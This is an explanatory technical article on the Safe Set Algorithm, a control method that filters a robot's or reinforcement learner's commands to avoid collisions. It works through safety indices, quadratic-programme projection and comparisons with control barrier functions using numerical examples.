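# The Safe Set Algorithm as a safety monitor for reinforcement learning

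## What the Safe Set Algorithm does

The Safe Set Algorithm is a control engineering method that keeps a robot from colliding with things. It checks the commands of any controller that drives the robot and changes them where necessary. Changliu Liu and Masayoshi Tomizuka introduced it in 2014 for robots that work near people. Since 2021 researchers have also placed it between a robot and a controller that is still learning by trial and error, so that the controller can experiment with fewer or no crashes. Chen and Liu (2023) call it a safety monitor in that role in *Safe and Sample-efficient Reinforcement Learning for Clustered Dynamic Environments*. Other papers use the terms safeguard, safety layer or safety filter.

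### Why a collision penalty comes too late

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by rewarding it. The robot's *state* is a list of numbers that describes its situation at each moment. The learner's *policy* assigns a command, called a *control*, to every state, and a *reward* function scores the outcome. For example, a point robot might move on a flat floor with one round obstacle in front of it. Its state is its position and velocity, and its control is an acceleration. The policy might be a neural network that outputs "speed up to the left" for one state and "brake" for another. The reward might be positive at a goal behind the obstacle, negative on a collision and zero otherwise, as in Chen and Liu's scheme.

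A learner of this kind doesn't know at first to avoid the obstacle, and the penalty changes its policy only after the robot has hit something, usually many times. Zhao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call such penalties "posterior measures" and argue that robots need prior measures, which keep them from entering unsafe states. The penalty can also teach the wrong behavior. When Chen and Liu trained a vehicle without a monitor to cross a field of 50 moving obstacles, it learned to wait at the bottom edge, where no obstacle could reach it.

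Some methods write a safety limit into the learning objective. Constrained policy optimisation, for instance, looks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected safety cost stays under a threshold. Because the threshold applies to an average, a limit of one collision per hundred runs still allows a crash in the next run. Zhao and colleagues call this a soft constraint. A hard constraint must hold at every time step of every run, including the first run of training, when the policy is still close to random. The Safe Set Algorithm imposes a hard constraint. Its protection does not depend on how much the policy has learned, but it does require a sound model of the robot and a safe control to switch to.

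### The safe set and the safety index

The user first defines which states are acceptable with a function φ0, called the *safety specification*. It is zero or negative exactly when the state is acceptable. For the point robot, φ0 can be the required distance from the obstacle minus the actual distance. Both are measured between centres, so the required distance has to cover the radii of both bodies. If the required distance is 1 metre, φ0 is −4 when the robot is 5 metres away and 0.2 when it is 0.8 metres away. The *safe set* is the set of all states with φ0 ≤ 0.

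A monitor that waited for the robot to reach the edge of this set would act too late. Suppose the robot heads straight for the obstacle at 2 metres per second and can brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, so it needs half a metre to stop. At 1.3 metres from the centre, it is still in the safe set, but no control can keep it out of the forbidden zone, since even full braking would stop it at 0.8 metres. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about a fast vehicle, and conclude that the monitor must keep the system within a smaller set that excludes such states.

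The *safety index*, written φ, defines that smaller set. Designers build it from the specification by adding a term for the speed of approach, so at the same distance, a robot approaching faster has a higher index. A negative index means the robot has a safety margin, and the monitor has to act when the index is zero or more.

### One time step of the monitor

At every control step, the monitor reads the state (where the robot and the obstacle are and how fast they move), receives the learner's proposed control, called the *reference control* u^r, and computes the index. If the index is negative, the monitor sends u^r to the motors unchanged. If the index is zero or positive, the monitor computes the *set of safe controls*, which are those that the motors can deliver and that make the index fall at a required rate. If u^r is in this set, the monitor still sends it unchanged. Otherwise, it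 sends the control in the set closest to u^r.

Suppose the point robot approaches an obstacle at 2 metres per second, the learner keeps proposing zero acceleration, and at this speed the index reaches zero 3 metres from the obstacle. At 5 metres the index is negative, so the monitor lets the robot coast. One second later the robot is at 3 metres. Suppose also that the index now falls fast enough only if the robot brakes at 3 metres per second squared or harder. The motors can brake at up to 4, so the safe controls along the line of travel range from 3 to 4. The learner proposes zero again, and the monitor sends 3 instead, the gentlest safe braking. If the learner had proposed 3.5, the monitor would have left it unchanged. As the robot slows down, the index drops below zero, and the monitor accepts whatever the learner proposes until the index reaches zero again.

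On digital hardware, this switching back and forth at zero can make the motion oscillate. Liu and Tomizuka (2018) point this out in *Robot Safe Interaction System for Intelligent Industrial Co-Robots* and refer to a smoothed version. In their system, the reference control comes from a motion planner rather than a learner. The monitor would work the same way with a learner, because its only inputs are a state and a proposed control.

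If every control obeys the rule, a robot that starts in the smaller set never leaves it. This property is called *forward invariance*. For example, a point robot that starts at rest 5 metres away never comes closer than 1 metre. Sometimes a robot starts outside the set, or a person walks up to it and puts it outside. The required rate of fall then brings the robot back, which is called *finite-time convergence*. If the index is 0.5 and must fall by at least 1 per second, it reaches zero within half a second.

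### Why the correction is quick to compute

Avoiding an obstacle might seem to call for a search through possible future paths, which would be slow. The algorithm replaces the search with a question about the present instant, and the form of the robot's equations makes that question easy. Liu and Tomizuka assume *control-affine dynamics*, written

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, f(x) is the part that happens without any control, and g(x)u is the part due to the control, which doubles when the control doubles. For the point robot, f turns the current velocity into a change of position and g turns the acceleration into a change of velocity. A car whose control is the angle of its front wheels does not fit, because its rate of turn depends on the tangent of that angle.

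With dynamics of this form, requiring the index to fall at a given rate or faster gives a linear inequality in u. For one obstacle, the controls that satisfy it are all the accelerations on one side of a straight line. These controls form a convex region, meaning that any control between two acceptable ones is also acceptable. Liu and Tomizuka single this out as the useful trick, because the acceptable positions around an obstacle form a region with a hole in it, which optimisation software handles badly.

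Finding the nearest point in such a region is a *quadratic programme*, a problem that minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. The braking example is a small one, which minimises (u − 0)² subject to 3 ≤ u ≤ 4 and gives u = 3. Standard solvers handle larger cases fast enough to run inside a control loop.

### Work before and during operation

The online computation is light because the difficult work of designing the index is done before the robot moves. Zhao and colleagues list what the design must achieve. Low values must occur only in safe states, and wherever the monitor may have to act, at least one available control must lower the index. The second requirement would be easy to meet if motors had no limits, but they do, and a carelessly designed index can require more braking than any motor can deliver. The set of safe controls would then be empty at the monitor's projection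 step.

Much of the later research concerns this offline stage. Carnegie Mellon University's *Research Overview*, a statement by Liu's group, lists several ways to find a good index: hand-derived rules, evolutionary optimisation, constrained reinforcement learning and sum-of-squares programming (a technique for proving that a polynomial is never negative). The group has also trained neural networks to serve as the index. These gave less conservative control but, according to the overview, come without a guarantee.

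The algorithm still has an offline and an online stage when no equations for the robot are available. *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (2022) describes a monitor that uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction together with its uncertainty. Offline, the procedure goes through a grid of states, samples controls in each until it finds one that meets the safety condition, and then sets the parameters of the safety index. Online, it searches for a safe control along several directions, because the learned model is not control-affine and a quadratic programme no longer applies. Since the learned model is not exact, the method guarantees only with probability 1 − δ that a state with an index of zero or less leads to another such state.

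The index can also change while the robot is running. Carnegie Mellon University reports a method that adjusts it in real time, such as when a robot dog suddenly carries a heavy load and can no longer turn away from obstacles as quickly.

### Origins

The Safe Set Algorithm builds on a condition that Nagumo found in the 1940s, under which a system never leaves a set. Mathematicians later rediscovered it several times, as *Control Barrier Functions*, by Ames, Coogan and colleagues, recounts. In terms of the safety index φ, the condition is that φ must not be increasing at any point where φ = 0. A trajectory has to cross this boundary to leave the set, and it cannot cross while φ is level or falling there. The Safe Set Algorithm adds a margin, so that φ must fall rather than stay level, and also applies this requirement to states already outside the set.

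Khatib (1986) proposed a similar method for robots, called artificial potential fields, in which obstacles push the robot away with an imaginary force. Collision avoidance had until then been left to high-level planning, and potential fields moved part of it into the fast control loop. They also worked with moving obstacles. Wei and Liu (2019), in *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions*, put this method and the Safe Set Algorithm into one mathematical framework. In the simple form they analyse, the potential field adds a push along the slope of the safety function, scaled by a constant that an engineer tunes. The Safe Set Algorithm instead calculates how much correction is needed and adds only that much.

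Liu and Tomizuka published the algorithm, which grew out of Liu's doctoral work, in *Control in a Safe Set*, a 2014 American Society of Mechanical Engineers conference paper. The same year, Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada introduced the modern control barrier function, a closely related method whose constraint applies in all states, not only dangerous ones.

For several years, the research continued to focus on people and machines in shared spaces. *Safe Exploration* (2015) extended the method to cases where the robot's uncertainty about a person changes during the encounter. Three years later, Liu and Tomizuka tested it on an industrial arm, using a slow planner to compute a long-term plan and the Safe Set Algorithm to correct that plan at a much higher rate. They acknowledged that safety holds only under assumptions about how people behave, and that someone who wants to collide with an arm bolted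 to the floor can always do so.

Zhao and colleagues extended the algorithm to reinforcement learning in 2021, in a short first version of their paper. They also removed the need for equations of motion, so their monitor requires only *black-box dynamics*, such as a simulator that returns the next state for any state and control. Chen and Liu kept the equations and worked on crowded scenes instead.

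### Present use

The developers' most detailed recent account is *SPARK*, by Sun, Chen and colleagues, which describes a software toolbox built around the Safe Set Algorithm. It runs on the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot with 29 degrees of freedom, of which the experiments use 20. An Apple Vision Pro headset tracks the person nearby. The software encloses the robot's arm joints and the person's hands in imaginary spheres and computes a separate index for every pair of spheres that might touch.

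They ran three kinds of trial. In the first, the robot held a fixed pose while a person reached towards its arms from various angles. In the second, it traced a circle with its right hand while the person got in the way. In the third, it followed a remote human operator who was trying to pick up objects from a table that the person was also reaching for. In each trial, the commands passed through while the person kept away. When a hand came too close, the robot moved away, using its waist as well as its arms in the circle trial, and it resumed its task once the hand had withdrawn. Because the person approaches the robot, the robot's ability to return to the safe set matters at least as much as its ability to stay there. Sun and colleagues present the trials as case studies, with pictures and descriptions but no collision counts, so the trials are evidence that the method runs on a complicated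 machine but don't measure how often it fails.

Industrial arms remain the other main application. *Safe Interactive Industrial Robots using Jerk-based Safe Set Algorithm* argues that existing collaborative robots soften impacts but do not avoid them, and adapts the algorithm to the limits on how an industrial arm can move. Liu's group also works with industrial partners on assembly lines where a robot holds the workpiece for a person, and on weld washing, a surface-finishing job that the company Instinct Robotics is now commercialising. In its overview, the group credits its "safe control" methods in general for weld washing and does not name the Safe Set Algorithm, so it is unclear how much of the original monitor is in that product.

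## Writing a safety index for an obstacle

The safety specification for one obstacle is φ0 = d_min − d, the required distance minus the actual distance. This function can't serve as the safety index for a robot whose control is an acceleration, because its rate of change doesn't depend on the control and, at a given distance, its value is the same whether or not the robot can still stop in time.

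### Why distance alone is not enough

Put the obstacle at the origin and let p be the position of the point robot, v its velocity and u its acceleration. The unit vector p̂ = p/d points from the obstacle to the robot. The distance then changes at the rate

ḋ = p̂·v,

which is the part of the velocity that points away from the obstacle, and is negative when the robot approaches. So φ̇0 = −p̂·v, and u does not occur in it. If the monitor had to pick an acceleration that makes φ0 fall, then at any given instant either all accelerations would qualify or none would. The acceleration appears only in the second derivative, so φ0 has a *relative degree* of two, the number of times one must differentiate it before the control shows up. Tan, Shaw Cortez and Dimarogonas, in *High-order Barrier Functions*, give position constraints on mechanical systems as their example of this difficulty.

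The other defect is that φ0 does not depend on velocity. In the introductory example, a robot 1.3 metres from the obstacle's centre and approaching at 2 metres per second could no longer stop in time, but its φ0 is −0.3, the same as for a robot at rest in that place. An index that distinguishes the two robots has to include velocity, which also makes its first derivative depend on the control.

### The general form

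In their 2014 paper, Liu and Tomizuka built the index by adding time derivatives of the specification. Zhao and colleagues restate the general form as

φ = φ0* + k1·φ̇0 + k2·φ̈0 + … + kn·φ0⁽ⁿ⁾,

where φ0⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth time derivative of φ0, the k's are constants, and φ0* is a reshaped version of the specification. The form comes with three conditions.

One condition is that all roots of the equation 1 + k1·s + … + kn·sⁿ = 0 must be negative real numbers. With a single derivative term, the only root is −1/k1, so k1 must be positive. Without any reshaping, keeping φ0 + k1·φ̇0 at or below zero means that φ0 may rise no faster than −φ0/k1. With k1 = 2 seconds, a robot may approach the forbidden zone at up to 0.25 metres per second when it is half a metre away, and at up to 0.05 metres per second when it is a tenth of a metre away. The robot therefore slows down as it nears the boundary and does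 not cross it. Complex roots would allow it to overshoot the boundary, as a weakly damped spring swings past its resting point.

The control must also appear after exactly one differentiation of the last term, φ0⁽ⁿ⁾. If the designer adds too few derivatives, the control does not appear in φ̇. If the designer adds too many, the control appears in φ itself, and the monitor would need the control before it could compute the index. For a robot with acceleration control, the right last term is φ̇0.

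Finally, φ0* must be zero or negative in exactly the same states as φ0. The designer can therefore change how steeply the index rises near the obstacle, but not what counts as too close.

Tan and colleagues derive a similar condition on the roots from a chain of functions. They write the specification with the opposite sign, h = d − d_min, and define ψ1 = ḣ + α1(h), ψ2 = ψ̇1 + α2(ψ1), and so on, where each α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. If α1(h) is a1·h, with a1 positive, then ψ1 equals −a1 times the index φ0 + k·φ̇0 with k = 1/a1. If all the α's are linear, the polynomial of the chain factors into (s + a1)(s + a2)…, whose roots are −a1, −a2 and so on. An engineer who picks positive rates a1, a2 and so on therefore gets admissible constants without solving for roots. Tan and colleagues also allow nonlinear α's, for which the polynomial test has no direct equivalent.

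### The index for one obstacle

For the point robot, φ0 = d_min − d gives φ̇0 = −ḋ. The usual reshaped specification is φ0* = d_min² − d², which has the same sign as φ0 because distances are never negative. Putting the two into the general form with one derivative term gives

φ = d_min² − d² − k·ḋ.

The last term raises the index when the robot approaches the obstacle and lowers it when the robot moves away. Since the first two terms are squared distances, k is measured here in metres times seconds, not in seconds.

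The added term contains the derivative of d, not of d², because the general form differentiates φ0 and not φ0*. Chen and Liu, however, define the specification itself as d_min² − d². Its derivative is −2d·ḋ, so the general form would give d_min² − d² − 2kd·ḋ, yet their index uses −k·ḋ. *Safe Interactive Industrial Robots using Jerk-based Safe Set Algorithm* starts from d_min − d, whose derivative does give −k·ḋ. Both specifications define the same safe set, so Chen and Liu's index is still valid. But the choice of derivative affects when the monitor intervenes. With d_min = 1 and k = 2, a robot 5 metres from the obstacle brings the index with −k·ḋ to zero only when it approaches at 12 metres per second. With −2kd·ḋ, 1.2 metres per second is enough, so the monitor would interfere with a slow robot that is still far away.

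### What σ, n and k do

Zhao and colleagues use a more flexible version with three constants,

φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − k·ḋ.

If there are several obstacles, they compute this for each one with the same constants and take the largest value as the index. The effect of each constant shows in the fastest approach that the index tolerates, that is, the speed at which φ reaches zero. For a required distance of 1 metre, these speeds in metres per second are:

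| Constants | At 1.2 m | At 1.5 m | At 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1, k = 2, σ = 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| n = 2, k = 2, σ = 0 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 4.00 |
| n = 2, k = 4, σ = 0 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 2.00 |
| n = 2, k = 2, σ = 0.44 | 0 | 0.41 | 3.78 |

The constant k is the weight on approach speed. Doubling k halves the allowed approach speed at every distance, so the monitor acts earlier. The robot in the introductory example, which had an index of zero at a distance of 3 metres and an approach speed of 2 metres per second, has n = 2 and k = 4.

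The exponent n sets how quickly the tolerated speed grows with distance. With n = 1, it grows in proportion to the remaining gap. With n = 2, the robot can move much faster far from the obstacle, but it has to slow down more as it approaches.

The constant σ is an extra margin that doesn't depend on speed. Adding it has the same effect as raising the required distance to the nth root of d_minⁿ + σ, which is 1.2 metres in the last row of the table. A positive σ breaks the rule that φ0* and φ0 must define the same safe states, since a robot at rest at 1.1 metres is acceptable under φ0 but has a positive index. This makes the index stricter than φ0, and a designer can remove the mismatch by using the larger distance in φ0 from the start.

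### How fast the index changes

The monitor needs φ̇ as a function of the control. Differentiating the index with n = 2 gives

φ̇ = −2d·ḋ − k·d̈.

To find d̈, write the rate of change of distance as d·ḋ = p·v and differentiate both sides, which gives ḋ² + d·d̈ = |v|² + p·u. Solving for d̈,

d̈ = (|v|² − ḋ²)/d + p̂·u.

The expression |v|² − ḋ² is the square of the robot's sideways speed. It appears because a robot flying past an obstacle in a straight line approaches it more and more slowly and then moves away, even without any control. Sideways motion therefore lowers φ̇, and lowers it more when the robot is closer to the obstacle.

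Substituting d̈ and collecting the terms with and without u separates φ̇ into two parts:

φ̇ = L_fφ + L_gφ·u,

L_fφ = −2d·ḋ − k(|v|² − ḋ²)/d,

L_gφ = −k·p̂ᵀ.

L_fφ and L_gφ are the *Lie derivatives* of φ. L_fφ is the rate at which the index would change if the robot coasted, and the row vector L_gφ gives the effect of each component of the control on that rate. Wei and Liu define them as the gradient of φ multiplied by f and g, the functions in the control-affine dynamics. For the point robot, the state is (p, v), f(x) is (v, 0), and g(x) adds the acceleration to the rate of change of v but not to that of p.

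L_gφ points towards the obstacle and has length k, so accelerating directly away from the obstacle at 1 metre per second squared lowers φ̇ by k, wherever the robot is. However, the motors can't always deliver enough acceleration. For example, a robot 3 metres away that approaches head-on at 4 metres per second, with n = 2, k = 2 and σ = 0, has an index of zero and an L_fφ of 24. It has to brake at 12 metres per second squared just to keep the index from rising. Motors limited to 4 metres per second squared can't do that, so designers have to fit k, n and σ to the actuators.

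For a vehicle that accelerates along its heading and turns, Zhao and colleagues instead use ḋ = −v·cos α and d̈ = −a·cos α + v·w·sin α, where α is the angle between the heading and the direction to the obstacle, v is the speed, a is the acceleration along the heading and w is the rate at which α changes. When the vehicle points straight at the obstacle, sin α is zero, so only braking has an immediate effect on the index. At larger angles, turning away helps as well.

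If the obstacle moves, p and v become the robot's position and velocity relative to it, and d̈ depends on the obstacle's acceleration as well as the robot's. Chen and Liu's vehicle can sense obstacles' positions and velocities but not their accelerations. If an obstacle accelerates straight towards the vehicle at 1 metre per second squared, the true φ̇ rises by k, and the monitor cannot account for this increase.

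### The running example in numbers

From here on, the point robot has definite values. The obstacle stands still at the origin, d_min is 1 metre and k is 2. The robot is at (1.2, 0.9) and moves with velocity (−1.1, −0.2), mostly to the left and slightly downwards. Its distance is d = √(1.44 + 0.81) = 1.5, and the direction away from the obstacle is p̂ = (0.8, 0.6). The distance therefore changes at

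ḋ = 0.8·(−1.1) + 0.6·(−0.2) = −1 metre per second,

and the index is

φ = 1² − 1.5² − 2·(−1) = 0.75.

The specification φ0 is −0.5, so the robot is in the safe set, but its safety index is positive, so the monitor has to act. At this distance, the index is positive whenever the robot approaches the obstacle faster than 0.625 metres per second. If the robot were at rest, its index would be −1.25.

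For the rate of change, |v|² is 1.21 + 0.04 = 1.25, so the squared sideways speed is 1.25 − 1 = 0.25. This gives

L_fφ = −2·1.5·(−1) − 2·0.25/1.5 = 3 − 0.333 = 2.667,

L_gφ = −2·(0.8, 0.6) = (−1.6, −1.2).

If the robot coasts, the index rises by 2.667 per second at this instant. Each metre per second squared of acceleration to the right reduces that rate by 1.6, and each one upwards reduces it by 1.2. An acceleration of 1.333 metres per second squared directly away from the obstacle would hold the index level, and a larger one would lower it. Acceleration at right angles to p̂, such as along (−0.6, 0.8), has no immediate effect on the rate, because 1.6·(−0.6) + 1.2·0.8 = 0, but it builds up sideways speed, which helps a moment later.

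### Velocity control and robot arms

The number of derivatives the index needs depends on which quantity the robot takes as its command. Some robots take a velocity, and Wei and Liu use such a model to describe potential fields. The control u is then the velocity and appears directly in ḋ = p̂·u, so the index needs only the distance. It becomes φ = d_min² − d², with φ̇ = −2p·u for a stationary obstacle. In the example position, L_fφ is zero, L_gφ is (−2.4, −1.8), and the index is −1.25 at any speed. The monitor can wait until the robot reaches the 1-metre boundary because the model assumes that the robot can stop instantly. This index would cause the late braking described above if it were applied to a robot with real inertia.

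An arm has no single position, so d becomes the distance between the closest points on the arm and the obstacle. Liu and Tomizuka use a two-link planar arm that hands a workpiece to a person's left hand. The safe set contains the states in which every part of the arm is at least d_min from the person's right hand. The state is the two joint angles and their velocities, and the control is the joint accelerations, so f and g have the same structure as for the point robot. In *Designing Robot Behavior in Human-Robot Interactions*, Liu (2017) treats a planar arm as well, and simulates an arm with six joints.

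The Jacobian matrix J converts joint velocities into the velocity of the closest point. By the chain rule, L_gφ becomes −k·p̂ᵀJ, and L_fφ gains a term for the change in J as the arm moves. Suppose both links are 1 metre long, the first lies along the horizontal axis and the second points straight up, so the tip is at (1, 1). If a hand is at (2.5, 1), the tip is the closest point and p̂ is (−1, 0). For k = 2, L_gφ is then (−2, −2). Turning either joint anticlockwise moves the tip away from the hand.

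The general form requires the control to appear after one differentiation, but in some arm positions it does not. If the same arm is stretched out straight and the hand is directly in line with it, both joints can move the tip only sideways. L_gφ is then (0, 0), so no joint acceleration changes φ̇ at that instant. Tan and colleagues address this problem for barrier functions with a construction that lets the relative degree vary within the safe region. The closest point can also jump from one part of the body to another. In one simulation in *Safe Interactive Industrial Robots*, the part of the person closest to the robot changed from the left arm to the trunk, then to the head and back to the trunk. The distance stays continuous at such a jump, but its derivatives can change abruptly, and so can the index.

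### Jerk control

Industrial arms often can't change their acceleration at will either, because their controllers limit the *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. A command that jumps from 0 to 4 metres per second squared between two control steps may exceed that limit. The FANUC arm in *Safe Interactive Industrial Robots using Jerk-based Safe Set Algorithm* accepts 125 position commands per second and requires the jerk to stay within bounds. The paper therefore treats jerk as the control and acceleration as part of the state.

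The specification d_min − d then has a relative degree of three, so the index needs two derivative terms:

φ = d_min² − d² − λ1·ḋ − λ2·d̈.

Here λ1 and λ2 are the constants k1 and k2 of the general form, and λ does not denote the rate at which the index must fall. The third derivative of d, which contains the jerk, appears in φ̇. The equation 1 + λ1·s + λ2·s² = 0 has two negative real roots, possibly equal, when both constants are positive and λ1² is at least 4λ2. The paper's main setting is λ1 = 3 and λ2 = 1, which gives roots of about −0.38 and −2.62.

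In the running example, λ1 = 2 and λ2 = 1 are also admissible, with a double root at −1. The index is then 0.583 minus the robot's current acceleration away from the obstacle. If the robot is coasting, the index is 0.583, which is still positive. If it is already accelerating away at 1 metre per second squared, the index is −0.417 and the monitor does nothing. The acceleration index is 0.75 in both cases because it does not include the robot's current acceleration.

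At run time, the method requires φ to be zero or less at the next time step, 8 milliseconds later. This condition is not linear in the jerk, but because the step is so short, the paper drops the higher-order terms. The result is a linear constraint that a quadratic programme can handle together with the jerk limits. The paper gives no formula for choosing constants that always leave a permitted jerk available, and instead checks its choice on sampled states.

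The two constants behaved as expected in a simulated encounter in which a person walked up to the arm and stepped back. Raising λ1 from 6 to 8 with λ2 at 6 increased the smallest distance between them from 0.317 to 0.382 metres. Raising λ2 from 6 to 8 with λ1 at 6 reduced it from 0.317 to 0.284 metres, because the person was slowing down during the approach and a larger λ2 makes slowing down reduce the estimated danger more.

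The researchers used the same encounter to compare the jerk version with the original algorithm, clipping the original's acceleration commands to the jerk limits. The jerk version (λ1 = 3, λ2 = 1) stayed at least 0.446 metres from the person and was active for 0.352 seconds. The original (k = 3) came as close as 0.360 metres, was active for 0.872 seconds and moved more abruptly. Both stayed far outside the required 0.05 metres, so the comparison is evidence of smoother motion but not of fewer collisions, and it uses only one human trajectory. The paper reports one handover task on the real arm, in which the robot brought a power drill to a person who raised his hand towards it. The robot drew back, waited for the hand to settle and completed the delivery.

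## Projecting the learned control onto the safe controls

In the running example, the point robot is 1.5 metres from the obstacle and its index is 0.75. If the robot coasted, the index would rise by 2.667 per second. Suppose the learner proposes the reference control u^r = (−1, 1), an acceleration to the left and upwards, and the designer requires the index to fall by at least η = 0.5 per second.

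### The safe controls form a half-plane

Written with the two Lie derivatives, the requirement φ̇ ≤ −η becomes

L_fφ + L_gφ·u ≤ −η.

At any one instant L_fφ and L_gφ are fixed numbers, so the inequality is linear in u. In the running example it is 2.667 − 1.6·u_x − 1.2·u_y ≤ −0.5, or

1.6·u_x + 1.2·u_y ≥ 3.167.

When the control has more than two components, the boundary of the safe controls is a flat surface instead of a straight line, so Zhao and colleagues call the set of safe controls a half-space. L_gφ is perpendicular to the boundary and points to the unsafe side.

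Since L_gφ is −2p̂ᵀ here, dividing the constraint by 2 gives p̂·u ≥ 1.583. The robot must accelerate away from the obstacle at no less than 1.583 metres per second squared, and its sideways acceleration is unconstrained. The learner's proposal has p̂·u^r = −0.2, a slight acceleration towards the obstacle, which would make the index rise by 3.067 per second.

The monitor therefore solves the quadratic programme

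minimise |u − u^r|² subject to L_fφ + L_gφ·u ≤ −η and the actuator limits.

### The solution for one constraint

With a single constraint and no actuator limits, the programme has a solution that fits on one line. The shortest way from u^r to the boundary is perpendicular to it, because any movement along the boundary adds distance without lowering φ̇. So the answer has the form u = u^r − s·L_gφᵀ for some number s ≥ 0. Putting this into the constraint with equality gives

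L_fφ + L_gφ·u^r − s·|L_gφ|² = −η,

and solving for s gives

s = (L_fφ + L_gφ·u^r + η) / |L_gφ|².

The numerator is the amount by which the proposed control misses the required rate. If it is zero or negative, u^r is already safe and the monitor sets s to zero. The 2019 overview of control barrier functions by Ames and colleagues gives the same kind of closed form for its own quadratic programme, also with one constraint and no limits on the control.

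In the running example, the numerator is 2.667 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 3.567 and |L_gφ|² is 4, so s is 0.892. The monitor adds 0.892·(1.6, 1.2) = (1.427, 1.070) to the learner's control and sends

u = (0.427, 2.070).

The correction is easier to follow when u^r is split into a part along p̂ and a part at right angles to it:

| | Along p̂ = (0.8, 0.6) | Along (−0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's control u^r | −0.2 | 1.4 |
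| Control sent to the motors | 1.583 | 1.4 |

The monitor changes only the acceleration towards or away from the obstacle. The learned control was directed around the obstacle to the upper left, and the monitor leaves all of that sideways acceleration unchanged. Wei and Liu call the part of the control along L_gφ the safety component and the part at right angles the efficiency component, since only the safety component affects φ̇ at that instant. The monitor would also change the efficiency component if the programme weighted some directions more heavily than others.

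### Limits and several obstacles

Clipping the closed-form answer to fit a real motor's limits can make it unsafe. If each component of the acceleration must stay between −1.5 and 1.5, clipping changes the answer from (0.427, 2.070) to (0.427, 1.5). The acceleration away from the obstacle is then only 1.241, and the index rises by 0.184 per second instead of falling by 0.5. Including the limits in the quadratic programme gives (0.854, 1.5), which makes up for the missing upward acceleration by accelerating more to the right. This also reduces the learner's sideways acceleration from 1.4 to 0.688.

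A second obstacle adds another linear constraint, and a correction that satisfies it may violate the first obstacle's constraint. Chen and Liu therefore include one inequality in the programme for every obstacle with a positive index, along with the vehicle's limits, and solve them together.

Closed forms exist for more than one constraint, but they require different formulas for different cases. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2017) derive one for two inequalities, a strict one for safety and a soft one for the task, where the formula depends on which of them is binding. For the point robot with one obstacle and four limits, the nearest safe control could be u^r itself, a point on one of five lines, or one of up to eight points where two of those lines cross. A robot with 20 joints has too many combinations to write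 out, so a numerical solver has to find the right one. Solvers are usually fast enough for this. Ames and colleagues mention controllers of this type that ran on a walking robot and on scale cars at 200 to 1,000 steps per second.

### When no control qualifies

If the limit instead applies to the total acceleration, so that |u| may not exceed 1.5 metres per second squared, the greatest acceleration away from the obstacle is 1.5, in the direction p̂. The constraint requires 1.583, so the set of safe controls is empty and the programme has no solution.

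If the program applies full acceleration away from the obstacle, (1.2, 0.9), the index still falls by 0.333 per second, although this is less than the required 0.5. If the program instead falls back on the learner's control, scaled down to the limit if necessary, the index rises by about 3 per second.

*Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (2025) compares three ways of handling safety constraints that cannot all be met, using a simulated humanoid. The plain Safe Set Algorithm in effect ignored the obstacles whenever its optimisation problem had no solution. A relaxed variant allowed some violation of the constraints but sometimes traded safety for progress on the task. A projected variant minimised the violation separately, before considering the task, and had the smallest violations of the three.

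The same experiment shows that the share of solvable programmes is a poor measure of safety. The plain algorithm often scored higher on it than the two safer variants. The simulation had physical collisions switched off, so the robot's limbs could swing through an obstacle into empty space, where few constraints applied and the next programme was easy to solve. The safer variants kept the limbs close to the obstacles without touching them, so their programmes were harder to solve.

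### Dynamics that are not control-affine

The safe controls form a half-space because the control enters the dynamics linearly. For a general system ẋ = F(x, u), the condition becomes ∇φ·F(x, u) ≤ −η, where ∇φ is the gradient of the index, and its boundary in control space can be curved. The safe controls may even fall into separate pieces. If φ̇ were 2 − u² for a single control u and had to be −2 or less, the safe controls would be those at or above 2 and those at or below −2, while those in between, such as zero, would be unsafe. A quadratic programme can't represent such a set, and a solver that improves its answer step by step may settle in the wrong piece.

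A change of variable sometimes solves the problem. For a car steered by its front-wheel angle, an engineer can treat the tangent of that angle as the control and convert the answer back to an angle. This gives the nearest safe control measured in tangents, which is not exactly the nearest in angles. Where no such substitution exists, the monitor must use a linear approximation around the current control or search through sampled controls.

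### When the constraint applies

The Safe Set Algorithm constrains the control only when φ ≥ 0, whereas a control barrier function constrains it in every state. Zhao and colleagues write both constraints as φ̇ ≤ −η(φ), where the limit on φ̇ depends on the index φ. In the Safe Set Algorithm, η(φ) is a positive constant when φ ≥ 0 and minus infinity when φ < 0, which removes the constraint. In a control barrier function, η(φ) is λφ for some positive λ. When the index is negative, −λφ is positive, so the index may rise, but its maximum rate of increase shrinks as it nears zero.

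For example, a robot with d_min = 1 and k = 2 heads straight for the obstacle at 1 metre per second while its learner proposes to coast. Its index is 3 − d² and rises by 2d per second. The Safe Set Algorithm leaves the control unchanged until the index reaches zero at 1.73 metres, where the monitor must immediately brake at 1.98 metres per second squared. Under a control barrier function with λ = 1, the constraint takes effect at 3 metres, and the required braking starts at zero and grows from there. With λ = 4, the constraint takes effect at 2 metres. A large λ therefore makes the barrier function behave more like the Safe Set Algorithm, with a later and sharper response.

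A smooth response requires early braking, but barrier functions used to be much stricter. The 2019 overview by Ames and colleagues describes earlier versions that did not let the safety margin shrink anywhere in the safe set, so a robot could never approach anything, even from far away. The modern condition lets the margin shrink while it is large. Ames and colleagues call it minimally restrictive because, for any closed and bounded set that has a regular boundary and that some controller can keep the system inside, some rate function satisfies the condition. A particular λ can still be restrictive, as the robot braking at 3 metres shows.

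A constraint that always applies has another disadvantage when there are many obstacles. Chen and Liu trained a vehicle among 50 moving obstacles with both methods, using the same index. The vehicle collided in 1.8 percent of episodes with the control barrier function and in 0.8 percent with the Safe Set Algorithm. They explain that the barrier function also imposed constraints for nearby obstacles that posed no danger, which left fewer controls for avoiding the dangerous ones. The test ran for 50 episodes with each of ten random seeds, so there were about nine collisions with the barrier function and four with the Safe Set Algorithm. This is weak evidence for a difference in safety, but the explanation follows from the geometry, since adding a constraint can only shrink the set of safe controls.

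Once the safety index is positive, a constant rate of decrease brings it back to zero within a bounded time, while a rate proportional to the index only guarantees that it shrinks towards zero.

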